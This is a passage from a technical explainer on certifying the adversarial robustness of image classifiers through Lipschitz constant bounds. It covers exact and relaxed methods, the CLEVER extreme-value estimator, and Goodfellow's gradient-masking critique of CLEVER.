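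Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) make the simplest use of this information in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*. If a ReLU is off throughout the ball, they delete its row from the weight matrix before it and its column from the matrix after it. Then they multiply the spectral norms of the remaining matrices. Deleting rows or columns never increases a spectral norm, so the result is never larger than the global product. In the example, the second ReLU is off on the ball of radius 1, so the first layer shrinks to the row $(3, 0)$ and the second to the number 1. The product of their norms is 3, which is the exact local constant.

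This method requires a round of power iteration for every layer and every image. The gain depends on how many units are inactive, so Huang and colleagues trained networks to have more of them. They also capped each ReLU at a learned threshold, which makes it constant above the threshold as well as below zero. More than 45% of the rows and columns could then be removed.

Fast-Lip, which comes from the 2018 work of Weng and colleagues on fast certificates for ReLU networks, and RecurJac, a stronger successor, propagate bounds on the gradient itself. Suppose the derivatives of one layer's inputs with respect to the image lie between the matrices $A$ and $B$, entry by entry. A ReLU that is on leaves its row unchanged, and one that is off sets it to zero. An undecided ReLU multiplies the row by an unknown number between 0 and 1, so any positive lower bound drops to zero and any negative upper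 bound rises to zero. Call the new matrices $\hat A$ and $\hat B$. If $W^+$ holds the positive weights of the next layer and $W^-$ the negative ones, the derivatives after that layer lie between

$$W^+\hat A + W^-\hat B \quad \text{and} \quad W^+\hat B + W^-\hat A.$$

At the last layer, taking the larger absolute value of each entry's two bounds gives a vector whose dual norm bounds the local Lipschitz constant, so the same calculation works for $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$. Unlike LipSDP, it also uses the biases, because they shift the intervals that determine which ReLUs are off.

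Kuang and colleagues place RecurJac and a 2022 method by Shi and colleagues in this family, and note that such bounds become uninformative on a large domain. On a wide ball, nearly every ReLU is undecided, and the intervals widen from layer to layer. If a ball is so small that no ReLU changes state inside it, the network is linear there and its local constant is the norm of a single matrix. But the certificate cannot exceed the radius of the ball, so the useful radii lie in between. In the example, any ball with a radius from 0.667 to 2 gives the full certificate. Beyond 2, the second ReLU can switch on, the constant jumps to 4.24, and the ratio falls to 0.471.

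### Exact computation

Jordan and Dimakis obtained exact local constants in 2020 with mixed-integer linear programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose the input $y$ of a ReLU lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$ on the ball. A variable $a$ that is either 0 or 1 records whether the ReLU is on, and four linear inequalities describe its output $z$:

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge y, \qquad z \le u\,a, \qquad z \le y - l\,(1 - a).$$

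These inequalities force $z = y$ if $a = 1$ and $z = 0$ if $a = 0$. The gradient is made up of products of weights and these on-off variables, and similar inequalities can express each product. The solver then maximises the gradient's norm. Only undecided ReLUs need an on-off variable, but in the worst case the running time doubles with each one. Huang and colleagues describe this approach, like the semidefinite one, as typically practical only for small networks.

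Branch and bound can also compute the exact constant. A piecewise linear network divides the input space into regions and has a constant gradient in each. The example network has four regions, with gradients $(0,0)$, $(3,0)$, $(0,3)$ and $(3,3)$, and the global constant is the length of the longest gradient. *ExLipBaB* (2026) avoids visiting every region of a larger network. It keeps a list of parts of the input space, each with an upper bound on the gradient's length inside it, and repeatedly splits the part with the largest bound. When the largest bound equals the length of the longest gradient found so far, that length is the exact constant. If the user stops early, the largest bound is still a valid upper bound on the constant.

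An exact Lipschitz constant is mainly useful for judging bounds that take less compute. Anyone with enough compute to find the constant for one image can probably also run complete verification on that image, which gives a definite answer even where the ratio of margin to constant is smaller than the true distance.

### Training the network until the product is tight

Kuang and colleagues keep the easily computed bound, the product of the layers' norms, and change the network to make it tighter. They start with a deep network without activation functions whose layers multiply to the identity matrix, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The product of norms equals 1 only if every layer stretches all directions equally. Otherwise, some layers stretch directions that others shrink, and the product exceeds 1. Minimising the product without changing the function therefore recovers the true constant.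 In large nonlinear networks, many different sets of weights compute nearly the same function, so a training penalty on the product can push the network towards weights for which the bound is tight. The paper reports the same effect in trained nonlinear networks.

The ReLU limits how far this can go, because inactive units and biases can still hide a small true constant behind a large product. Kuang and colleagues replace each ReLU with the pair $(\cos x, \sin x)$. A small step in $x$ moves this pair by a step of the same length, so no signal shrinks inside the activation. Trigonometric identities also turn any biases into ordinary weights, where the norm accounts for them. For one hidden layer, $f(x) = A\cos(Wx) + B\sin(Wx)$, they prove that the true constant is at least

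$$\frac{K}{\sqrt{2}\,\kappa(W)},$$

where $K$ is the product bound and $\kappa(W)$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of $W$. If training brings $\kappa(W)$ close to 1, the product is at most about 41% too large. For an ordinary ReLU layer no such guarantee exists.

To reach a target constant $L^*$, training minimises the usual loss plus $\mu K$ and periodically multiplies $\mu$ by $K/L^*$, which strengthens the penalty when the bound $K$ is above the target and weakens it when $K$ is below. On MNIST, this gave the lowest training loss at seven of ten targets between 10 and 100, ahead of several architectures that satisfy semidefinite conditions by design. One of those architectures did better at the three strictest targets. The new activation mattered most at intermediate targets. With the same penalty, a ReLU network had six times the loss of the cosine-sine network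 at a target of 10, about twelve times at 27.8, and less than twice at 100. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method at every target, so the differences in training loss had little effect on accuracy on new images. MNIST is an easy dataset, and these results don't show how the method would perform on large photographs.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on the network's size and whether it can still be retrained. For a ReLU network, it makes sense to compute the product first and then rescale the layers, since both steps take little compute and the result may already be enough. A separate local computation for each image is justified when there are only a few to certify, but a system that must certify every input as it arrives needs a global constant computed in advance.

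| Network and task | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any size, standard layers | Product of norms by power iteration, with rescaling for ReLUs | Global upper bound, often far too large |
| Small, fully connected | LipSDP with one multiplier per unit | Tighter global upper bound in $\ell_2$ |
| Deep, fully connected | The methods of Xue and colleagues or *ECLipsE* | Global upper bound, equal or close to LipSDP |
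| Convolutional, for small images | The method of Pauli and colleagues | Global upper bound without unrolling |
| One image and a small radius | Bound propagation, or *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* | Local upper bound |
| Very small | Mixed-integer programming or *ExLipBaB* | Exact constant |
| Not yet trained | Product of norms as a training penalty | Global upper bound, much closer to the true constant |

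The Lipschitz constant is hardest to bound well for a large network trained without regard to it. The product of norms is often the only one of these bounds that can be computed for such a network, and for one like AlexNet it certifies a radius of practically zero.

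## Estimating the constant from sampled gradients with extreme value theory

Even for a large network trained without regard to its Lipschitz constant, backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, can compute the gradient of a score difference $g = f_c - f_j$ at any chosen input. This takes about as much computation as a few runs of the network. Certifying a radius requires the local cross-Lipschitz constant, which is the largest norm of this gradient in a ball around the image. Finding that maximum is much harder than evaluating the gradient at one point. CLEVER, which Weng and colleagues proposed in 2018, estimates it from a random sample of gradients.

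Even a small MNIST image has 784 pixel values, so no grid of test points can cover the ball. Jordan and Dimakis, whose exact method works only for small networks, concluded in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) that no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the local constant of a ReLU network with a useful guarantee. Luo and colleagues note that this result assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how long 3-SAT takes to solve.

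Plain sampling is unsafe because dividing the margin by the largest sampled gradient norm gives too large a radius unless the sample includes the steepest point. For example, in a ball of radius 2.1 around $(1, -2)$, the earlier two-unit network $g(x) = \text{ReLU}(3x_1) + 3\,\text{ReLU}(x_2) - 1$ has a gradient norm of 4.24 in only 0.6% of the ball and at most 3 elsewhere. A hundred random points all miss the steep part with probability 54%.

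Chen and colleagues use sampling more cautiously, taking the largest gradient norm at 50,000 random points as a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant and checking that none of their upper bounds falls below it. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) points out that the constant is a supremum over the whole input space, so data from only some of the inputs can support a lower confidence bound on it but not an upper bound. Weng and colleagues try to go beyond a lower bound by using the spread of the sampled values to infer how far the true maximum lies above the largest one.

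### The distribution of a maximum

The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem describes the limiting distribution of maxima, as the central limit theorem does for averages. It applies to the largest of $n$ independent draws from the same distribution. As $n$ grows, this maximum may drift away or its distribution may collapse to a point. If shifting and rescaling the maximum prevents this and makes its distribution converge, the limit belongs to one of three families. In the table, $a$ is the location parameter, $b > 0$ the scale and $c > 0$ the shape.

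| Family | Probability that the maximum is at most $y$ | Possible values | Arises, for example, from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | $\exp\left[-e^{-(y-a)/b}\right]$ | any $y$ | normally distributed values |
| Fréchet | $\exp\left[-\left(\frac{y-a}{b}\right)^{-c}\right]$ | $y > a$, no upper limit | values with a heavy tail, such as large fortunes |
| Reverse Weibull | $\exp\left[-\left(\frac{a-y}{b}\right)^{c}\right]$ | $y < a$ | values spread evenly over an interval |

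The reverse Weibull family is the only one with an upper limit, and it's easy to see where it comes from. Suppose the values can never exceed $L$, and the chance that one of them lands within $t$ of $L$ is about $k t^c$ when $t$ is small. All $n$ values then stay below $L - t$ with probability

$$(1 - k t^c)^n \approx \exp(-n k t^c),$$

which is the reverse Weibull formula with $a = L$. The right end-point of the fitted distribution is therefore the upper limit of the original values. When those values are gradient norms from a ball, that upper limit is the local Lipschitz constant.

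Gradient norms in the ball are bounded, which rules out the Fréchet family but not the Gumbel family. If the chance of landing within $t$ of the upper limit shrinks faster than any power of $t$, as $e^{-1/t}$ does, the values are bounded but their maxima still follow a Gumbel distribution. *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis* (2022), which estimates Lipschitz constants for control systems, is therefore not quite right to infer the reverse Weibull family from boundedness alone, on the grounds that only that family is bounded above. Boundedness makes the reverse Weibull family plausible, but its fit still has to be checked against the data.

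### The earlier method, based on slopes

Wood and Zhang (1996) had already used the same theorem in *Estimation of the Lipschitz constant of a function* to estimate the constant, which some algorithms need to find a function's global minimum. They sampled pairs of points and computed the slope between each pair, $|h(x) - h(y)| / |x - y|$. They then kept the largest slope from each sample of a fixed size, fitted a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima, and used its location parameter as the estimate.

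Computing slopes requires only the function's values, so the method also works on recorded data from a system whose equations are unknown. Control engineers still use it, and *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes it for recorded state transitions. In *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020), Knuth, Chou and colleagues applied it to a simulated quadrotor and a robot arm. They add a safety allowance to the fitted end-point $\hat a$, giving $\hat a + \Phi^{-1}(\rho)\,\xi$, where $\xi$ is the standard error of the fit, $\rho$ is the desired probability that the estimate is not too low, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts that probability into a number of standard errors. Their planner needs three such constants, so its safety guarantee holds with probability $\rho^3$. They note that the stated probability is valid only in the limit of infinitely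 many pairs per batch. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) estimates the density of the slopes directly, without choosing a family of distributions, and looks for its right-hand edge.

Slopes work badly for image classifiers because the slope between two random points reflects only the part of the gradient that lies along the line joining them. In $d$ dimensions that part is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the gradient's Euclidean length, or 1/55 for a CIFAR-10 image. Taking the largest of many slopes helps, but the estimated constant is still far too small and the radius far too large. On a seven-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, Weng and colleagues used slopes to estimate an average $\ell_2$ radius of 2.497 for randomly chosen rival classes, although an attack had already found adversarial examples at an average distance of 0.372. CLEVER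 avoids this source of error by measuring the full gradient at each point, and its average radius for the same network was 0.146.

### The CLEVER algorithm

For an image $x$ with predicted class $c$ and one rival class $j$, the procedure is:

1. Run the network on $x$ to get the score difference $g(x) = f_c(x) - f_j(x)$.
2. Draw 1,024 points uniformly at random from the ball of radius $R$ around $x$.
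3. Compute the gradient of $g$ at each point by backpropagation and take its dual norm.
4. Keep the largest of the 1,024 norms and discard the others.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 500 batch maxima.
6. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima by maximum likelihood and read off its end-point $\hat a$.
7. Return $\min(g(x)/\hat a,\; R)$.

This is the targeted score. For the untargeted score, the algorithm runs once against every rival class and returns the smallest result.

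With the paper's settings, one image and one target class require 512,000 gradients. On a GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card of the time, a batch took 2.9 seconds for MobileNet, 5.0 for ResNet-50 and 8.9 for Inception-v3, all ImageNet classifiers. The full 500 batches would take about 24, 42 and 74 minutes. An untargeted score for ResNet-50 would take about a month if each of the 999 rival classes got its own run. Weng and colleagues computed untargeted scores only for MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have ten classes each.

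They also found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave nearly the same score as 500, which cuts the time by a factor of five to ten. They advise starting with a small number of batches and doubling it until the score no longer changes much. A stable score can still be inaccurate, because a doubled sample will probably still miss a steep region that occupies a tiny part of the ball.

The paper sets $R = 5$ throughout, which is a large radius for images. An $\ell_2$ distance of 5 can shift every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by 23 brightness steps. In $\ell_\infty$, it is five times the whole range from black to white, so most of the sampled points aren't valid images. The theorem still holds for a large ball, because the maximum over it covers every small perturbation. But most samples fall far from the image, because almost all of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies next to its surface.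 With 3,072 dimensions and a radius of 5, half the volume lies within 0.0011 of the surface. CLEVER therefore measures gradients at a distance of about 5 from a CIFAR-10 image, while the attacks in the same paper found $\ell_2$ adversarial examples at average distances of roughly 0.15 to 2.

As an invented example, suppose the gradient norm equals $L$ at the image and falls off with distance $r$ as $L(1 - r^2/R^2)$, where $R$ is the radius of the ball. In 3,072 dimensions, the largest of 512,000 uniform samples would typically be less than 1% of the true maximum, $L$. Trained networks are evidently much less extreme, because otherwise CLEVER scores would exceed the attack distances by factors of a hundred. Their gradient norms seem to vary fairly little across the ball, and the method depends on that at least as much as on extreme value theory.

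### A small fit

Ten invented batch maxima are enough to show what the fitting step does:

3.56, 3.76, 3.89, 3.98, 4.07, 4.16, 4.24, 4.34, 4.45, 4.63.

These values closely follow a reverse Weibull distribution with $a = 5$, $b = 1$ and $c = 3$, so the right answer is 5. The density of the distribution is

$$p(y) = \frac{c}{b}\left(\frac{a-y}{b}\right)^{c-1} \exp\left[-\left(\frac{a-y}{b}\right)^{c}\right],$$

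and maximum likelihood looks for the $a$, $b$ and $c$ that make the product of the ten densities as large as possible. The table fixes the end-point $a$ at several values and uses the best $b$ and $c$ for each. The last column assumes a margin of 2.

| End-point $a$ | Best shape $c$ | Log-likelihood | Radius $2/a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.70 | 1.9 | −2.37 | 0.426 |
| 4.84 | 2.6 | −2.24 | 0.413 |
| 5.00 | 3.2 | −2.28 | 0.400 |
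| 5.50 | 5.0 | −2.46 | 0.364 |
| none (Gumbel) | – | −3.01 | – |

The peak is at 4.84. The fit has gone beyond the largest observation, 4.63, which by itself would have given a radius of 0.432, but it hasn't gone far enough, and the estimated radius of 0.413 is larger than the correct 0.400. (Strictly, this is only a local peak. For $c < 1$ the likelihood grows without limit as $a$ approaches the largest observation, so the software has to ignore that solution.)

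The peak is also very flat. A standard 95% interval for the end-point contains every value whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. Here the interval has no upper limit, because even the Gumbel distribution, which has no end-point, has a log-likelihood only 0.77 below the maximum. With five hundred maxima of the same shape, these differences would be about fifty times larger and the end-point estimate much more precise, which is the reason for collecting hundreds of batches. But CLEVER uses the fitted value without an allowance for statistical error like the one Knuth and colleagues add.

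### How well the distribution fits

Weng and colleagues checked every fit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed distribution of the maxima and the fitted one. They accepted a fit if the test did not reject it at the 5% level. The lowest share of accepted fits was 93.3%, for an MNIST network with bounded ReLUs (which stop growing above a threshold). For every other network, norm and type of target, the share was at least 98%, and often 100%.

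I would normally call this good agreement, but here it is weaker evidence than it looks.

The paper tests each distribution on the same 500 maxima used to fit it, which makes the test lenient. A properly calibrated test would reject about 5% of fits even if the maxima always came from the right family. The test is also sensitive mostly to the middle of the distribution, while the end-point lies beyond all the data. In the small example, curves with end-points of 4.84 and 5.5 fit the ten values almost equally well.

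For ReLU networks there is a more basic difficulty, and it follows from a theorem in the paper's own appendix. A ReLU network has only one gradient per linear region, and with $U$ units in a single hidden layer and $d$ inputs there are at most

$$M = \sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{U}{i}$$

regions, so the gradient norm takes at most $M$ different values and its distribution is a staircase. The maximum of a growing sample from such a distribution eventually reaches the top step and stays there. No shifting and rescaling turns this into one of the three limiting shapes, so the extreme value theorem does not strictly apply.

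A large network has so many steps that the sampled norms look continuous, and the reverse Weibull curve can still describe them well. But this fit is empirical, and no theorem guarantees that it holds beyond the data. If the steep region of the two-unit network filled only a millionth of the ball, there would be a 60% chance that all 512,000 samples missed it. In that case every batch maximum would be 3, and no fit to those maxima could recover the true value of 4.24.

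### Comparison with attacks

The main experiment covers 11 networks: four for MNIST, four for CIFAR-10, and the three ImageNet classifiers. The four networks for each smaller dataset are a network with one hidden layer, a seven-layer convolutional network, and two defended versions of the convolutional network, one using defensive distillation and the other bounded ReLUs. Weng and colleagues used 500 test images for each of these smaller networks and 100 for each ImageNet network. They tried three target classes per image: a random class, the class with the lowest predicted probability, and the class with the second-highest.

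They compared the scores with the adversarial examples found by two attacks, the Carlini–Wagner attack and an iterated version of the fast gradient sign method. Both attacks succeeded on every image, and Carlini–Wagner was nearly always the stronger in $\ell_2$. The table gives average $\ell_2$ distances for random targets.

| Network | CLEVER | Carlini–Wagner attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.227 | 2.005 | 0.61 |
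| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.146 | 0.372 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.299 | 0.647 | 0.46 |
| MobileNet | 0.439 | 0.603 | 0.73 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.466 | 0.595 | 0.78 |

The estimates are remarkably good for networks of this size. They are within a factor of three of the distortion an attack needs, whereas the product of spectral norms certified practically nothing for AlexNet. The gap is wider in $\ell_\infty$, where the average score for ResNet-50 with random targets was 0.002 and the better attack needed 0.012.

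Weng and colleagues take the small $\ell_2$ gap as a sign that the Carlini–Wagner attack is close to optimal, and suggest that a large gap may mean a stronger attack has yet to be found. Both conclusions require the score to be a true lower bound. A small gap is weak evidence about the attack if the score is too high, as is a large gap if the score is too low.

On very small networks, the score can be compared with the exact answer. In their other 2018 paper, on fast certificates for ReLU networks, Weng and colleagues compare CLEVER with the exact values from Reluplex and the certified bounds from Fast-Lin, which encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines. Each figure is an average over 100 images with random targets.

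| Network | Norm | Fast-Lin (certified) | CLEVER (estimate) | Exact | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers, 20 units each | $\ell_\infty$ | 0.031 | 0.043 | 0.078 | 0.081 |
| MNIST, 3 layers, 20 units each | $\ell_\infty$ | 0.023 | 0.039 | 0.068 | 0.081 |
| MNIST, 3 layers, 1,024 units each | $\ell_2$ | 0.439 | 1.244 | unknown | 2.039 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers, 1,024 units each | $\ell_2$ | 0.059 | 0.515 | unknown | 0.973 |

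On the two small networks, the average CLEVER score is a little over half the exact value, and an estimated lower bound should be below that value. The certified bound is lower still and shrinks quickly as networks grow. For the seven-layer network, the CLEVER score is almost nine times the certified bound. Existing proofs establish only that this network's average minimal perturbation is between 0.059 and 0.973.

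### Scores above a perturbation already found

An attack can refute a CLEVER score but cannot confirm one. If the score for an image is 0.5 and an attack finds an adversarial example at distance 0.4, the score is not a lower bound for that image. The fitted end-point is also too low. The attack reduced the difference in class scores from $g(x)$ to zero within a distance of 0.4, so the true constant is at least $g(x)/0.4$, but the fit returned $g(x)/0.5$.

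Against the Carlini–Wagner attack in $\ell_2$, the score was too high for 25% of Inception-v3 images with the least likely class as the target, 23% with a random target and 15% with the runner-up class. For ResNet-50 and MobileNet, the share was between 0% and 4%. Weng and colleagues note that the score was usually too high by only a small amount. In $\ell_\infty$, the scores were much further below the attack distances, and none of the ImageNet scores was too high. These shares are minimums, since a better attack might show that more scores were too high.

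Eleven networks with three targets each give 33 average $\ell_2$ scores. In 28 cases the average was below the average attack distance, and in these five it was above:

| Network | Target | CLEVER | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | runner-up | 1.383 | 1.128 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLUs | least likely | 3.312 | 2.349 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLUs | random | 2.565 | 1.923 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLUs | runner-up | 1.583 | 1.404 |
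| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | runner-up | 0.599 | 0.262 |

The last row is the worst, with an average score 2.3 times the average distance at which adversarial examples were already known. That network uses softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, so the staircase problem cannot be the cause. The cause might be sampling at a distance of 5, if the network is steeper near its images than far from them, but the paper doesn't investigate this.

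The CLEVER score and the attack distance can move in opposite directions when a network is modified. This matters for comparing networks, which an imperfect score could still do if its error affected all of them equally. For random targets, adding bounded ReLUs to the MNIST network raised its average CLEVER score from 1.227 to 2.565, while the average attack distance fell slightly, from 2.005 to 1.923. Weng and colleagues count this network among those that the defence made more robust, and it looks twice as robust by the score alone, but the attack distances show no improvement. For the CIFAR-10 network, bounded ReLUs lowered both the score and the attack distance, and defensive distillation raised both.

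A CLEVER score can therefore be too high, even though it is called an "estimated lower bound". Neither the score for a particular image nor the goodness-of-fit test shows whether it is, since every Inception-v3 fit passed the test. Running an attack exposes some of the bad scores, but the remaining ones are still only estimates. No known safety factor would make them sound. Dividing every score by 2.3 would bring all 33 averages down to the attack distances or below, but that factor comes from these networks and attacks, and Goodfellow argued later in 2018 that gradient masking can make the score far too high.

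## When the extreme-value estimate is wrong

Attacks exposed every CLEVER score now known to be too high. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) constructed a worse case, a fragile network that gets the highest score the algorithm can return and also resists gradient-based attacks.

### The staircase

Goodfellow puts a staircase function $h$ in front of an ordinary, undefended network $f$, so that the whole model computes $f(h(x))$. The staircase acts on each colour value separately:

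$$h(x) = \frac{\lceil cx \rceil}{c}.$$

With $c = 255$, $h$ rounds every value up to the next brightness level of an 8-bit image. An 8-bit image already contains only these levels, so $h$ leaves it unchanged. The models $f(h(x))$ and $f(x)$ therefore produce the same output on every 8-bit image and have the same 8-bit adversarial examples.

The staircase is flat between its jumps, and a random point has probability zero of landing on a jump, so all 512,000 sampled gradients are zero. No reverse Weibull curve fits 500 batch maxima of zero, but the natural estimate of the end-point, and so of the Lipschitz constant, is zero. The ratio of margin to constant is then infinite, and the algorithm returns its cap, $R = 5$. By comparison, the undefended CIFAR-10 convolutional network averaged only 0.146 for random targets.

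A function with jumps has no Lipschitz constant, and CLEVER is only meant for functions that have one. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a steep linear ramp that takes up a fraction $\delta$ of the step. This makes the model Lipschitz, and the chance of sampling a ramp still goes to zero as $\delta$ shrinks.

The ramps have to be extremely narrow for this to work on an image. In Goodfellow's drawing they fill a fifth of each step. At a random point near a CIFAR-10 image, about 600 of the 3,072 colour values would then sit on a ramp, each five times as steep as the function without the staircase. The sampled gradient norms would be about $\sqrt5$ times larger than before, and the score would fall. It rises only if nearly every sample misses the ramps in all 3,072 values at once. Suppose the steep regions fill one part in $10^8$ of the ball. The probability that 512,000 samples meet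 one is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-8})^{512{,}000} \approx 0.005,$$

or about 0.5%. Each ramp then occupies about $3 \times 10^{-12}$ of its step and multiplies the slope by $3 \times 10^{11}$. The true Lipschitz constant certifies practically nothing, and CLEVER returns 5.

Training is unlikely to produce such ramps by accident, but Goodfellow argues that computers produce staircase functions anyway. Numbers have finitely many bits, so every function a computer evaluates is either constant or moves in jumps. Strictly speaking, no network running on a computer satisfies CLEVER's assumptions. This matters less in practice because backpropagation differentiates the intended formula and ignores the tiny jumps due to rounding.

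His example of saturated sigmoid units is more serious. In 32-bit arithmetic, a sigmoid with input 20 rounds to exactly 1, and software that computes its derivative as $s(1-s)$ returns 0 instead of $2 \times 10^{-9}$. A sharp sigmoid is steep only in a narrow band, and if every sample falls outside that band, the function looks constant.

Someone who obtains a high score also can't tell from it whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed. Inspecting the gradients would identify the staircase function, since all 512,000 would be zero, but partly saturated units can produce small, varied gradients that a Weibull curve may fit well.

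### Masked gradients and attacks

These are all cases of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are uninformative even though adversarial examples still exist. Most strong attacks follow gradients, so masking can defeat the attack used to check the score. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) tested different attacks on masked and unmasked CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives the percentage of images still classified correctly at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255. AutoAttack, an ensemble of strong attacks, gives the best available estimate of the true percentage.

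| Defence | No attack | One gradient step | Many gradient steps | Gradient-free attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on many-step attacks (8/255) | 66.0 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 39.0 | 27.5 |
| Training on one-step attacks (16/255) | 71.0 | 77.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient clipping in training | 93.0 | 54.0 | 11.5 | 41.0 | 0.0 |
| Feature Scatter | 87.0 | 71.5 | 67.5 | 67.0 | 39.0 |

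The first network shows no sign of masking. The second is more accurate under the one-step attack than without it, yet has no robustness. Masking is harder to detect in Feature Scatter, a published defence, because its accuracy stays near 70% under three attacks and drops to 39% only under AutoAttack.

Gomes lists several warning signs. A gradient-free attack may beat the gradient-based ones, an attack with an unlimited budget may fail on some images, or accuracy may stay the same as the budget grows. A large gap between one-step attacks and stronger ones is another sign.

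Gradient masking can defeat an attack without inflating the CLEVER score, because CLEVER uses only the length of each gradient, not its direction. A long gradient that points the wrong way misdirects the attack but still lowers the score. Masking is a problem for CLEVER when it makes gradients short at nearly all the sampled points. Gomes found that the loss in the masked networks rose sharply close to the image and then fell again. CLEVER samples mostly far from the image, so it could easily miss such a rise, although Gomes did not compute CLEVER scores.

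### The reply from CLEVER's designers

In October 2018, Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that the score is a tool for network designers, who know how their network processes its input. The paper addresses each kind of masking separately.

The extreme-value estimate uses gradients computed from the logits, the raw class scores before the softmax. This avoids the softmax saturation that had made defensive distillation look strong. It does not help with saturated units in hidden layers, because the gradient still passes through those layers on its way back to the image.

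Their second argument is that random samples spread over a wide ball will probably escape a region of masked gradients around the image. This is reasonable if the network is flat near the image and normal elsewhere. Wide sampling doesn't help if the ramps are narrow everywhere, and it makes the estimate worse if the steep part is close to the image.

Weng and colleagues handle the staircase with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, which Athalye and colleagues had developed to break defences. The forward pass applies the real transformation $h$. The backward pass treats $h$ as the identity, on the assumption that $h(x) \approx x$, so the algorithm records the gradient of $f$ at $h(x)$. Weng and colleagues tried this on a 121-layer DenseNet, an ImageNet classifier, with 100 images and two gradient-masking transformations. One kept only the top 3 of the 8 bits in each colour value, and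 the other was JPEG compression at 75% quality. The table gives average $\ell_2$ scores.

| Transformation | Runner-up target | Random target | Least likely target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.142 | 0.356 | 0.447 |
| 3 bits per colour value | 0.102 | 0.262 | 0.347 |
| JPEG compression | 0.115 | 0.278 | 0.363 |

The scores fell by 19% to 28% instead of rising to 5, so the substitution clearly removes the false robustness, but it is less clear what the new scores estimate. The complete model has jumps and therefore no Lipschitz constant, so the scores can only describe the network that receives the transformed image. The transformation can turn a small change to the original image into a large one. If 100 colour values have brightness 31, raising each to 32 is an $\ell_2$ change of 0.039, but the 3-bit version of the image changes by 1.25, because each of those values jumps from 0 to 32.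 Even a perfect certificate for the network at a radius of 0.262 would not cover this change to the original image.

The substitution also requires someone to know which step masks the gradient and to have a smooth replacement for it. Narrow ramps are differentiable, so no software error prompts anyone to look. Weng and colleagues conclude that they have remedied Goodfellow's concerns. They have done so for a saturated softmax and, as far as the gradients go, for known input transformations, but his basic objection that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" still applies. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) repeats the objection two months later and describes CLEVER as having a soundness problem.

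### A second-order score

The same reply introduces a version of CLEVER that uses curvature. The original formula assumes that the score difference $g$ falls at the steepest rate in the ball all the way from the image to the decision boundary. The new one starts from the slope at the image and limits how quickly that slope can grow. Let $b$ be the dual norm of the gradient at $x$, and let $a$ be the largest norm of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, anywhere in the ball. Taylor's theorem then gives

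$$g(x+\delta) \ge g(x) - b\,\|\delta\|_p - \tfrac12 a\,\|\delta\|_p^2.$$

Setting the right-hand side to zero and solving for the size of $\delta$ gives the radius

$$r = \min\left(\frac{-b + \sqrt{b^2 + 2a\,g(x)}}{a},\; R\right).$$

With a margin of 2, $b = 3$ and $a = 4$, the radius is $(-3 + 5)/4 = 0.5$, provided $R$ is at least 0.5. If the gradient norm grows at the maximum rate, it reaches 5 at that distance, and the original formula on a ball of radius 0.5 gives a smaller radius, $2/5 = 0.4$.

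This is a true certificate if $a$ is a true upper bound, but Weng and colleagues estimate $a$ by sampling. They run power iteration on the Hessian at each random point and fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the batch maxima, as before. The method needs smooth activations such as tanh or softplus. A ReLU network's Hessian is zero wherever it exists, so the estimate of $a$ would be 0, and the formula would give the certificate for a linear network.

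On a seven-layer tanh network for CIFAR-10, the second-order score was higher than the first-order score for 82% of images when the target was the runner-up class, 46% when it was the least likely class and 24% when it was a random class. For random targets, the first-order score averaged 0.049 and the second-order score 0.036, compared with an attack distance of 0.264. Weng and colleagues note that the two scores are usually close. This closeness is weak support for either score, because both rely on random points from the same ball and can miss the same steep regions.

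### What the fit can and cannot establish

The fitting step can also fail when nothing masks the gradients. ReLU networks have piecewise constant gradients, so different batches can return exactly the same maximum. In the two-unit example, with a ball of radius 2.1, each batch of 1,024 points has a 99.8% chance of hitting the steep region, and all 500 batch maxima have a 42% chance of equaling 4.24. When they do, maximum likelihood has no solution, because the likelihood grows without limit as the Weibull curve narrows around 4.24. The software's estimate then depends on where its search starts and when it stops.

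In this case the largest sample is the exact Lipschitz constant, and no fit was necessary. But the maxima are also identical, at 3, if every sample misses the steep region, so you can't tell from identical maxima which has happened. Large networks have so many linear regions that exact ties should be rare, but ties are easy to count.

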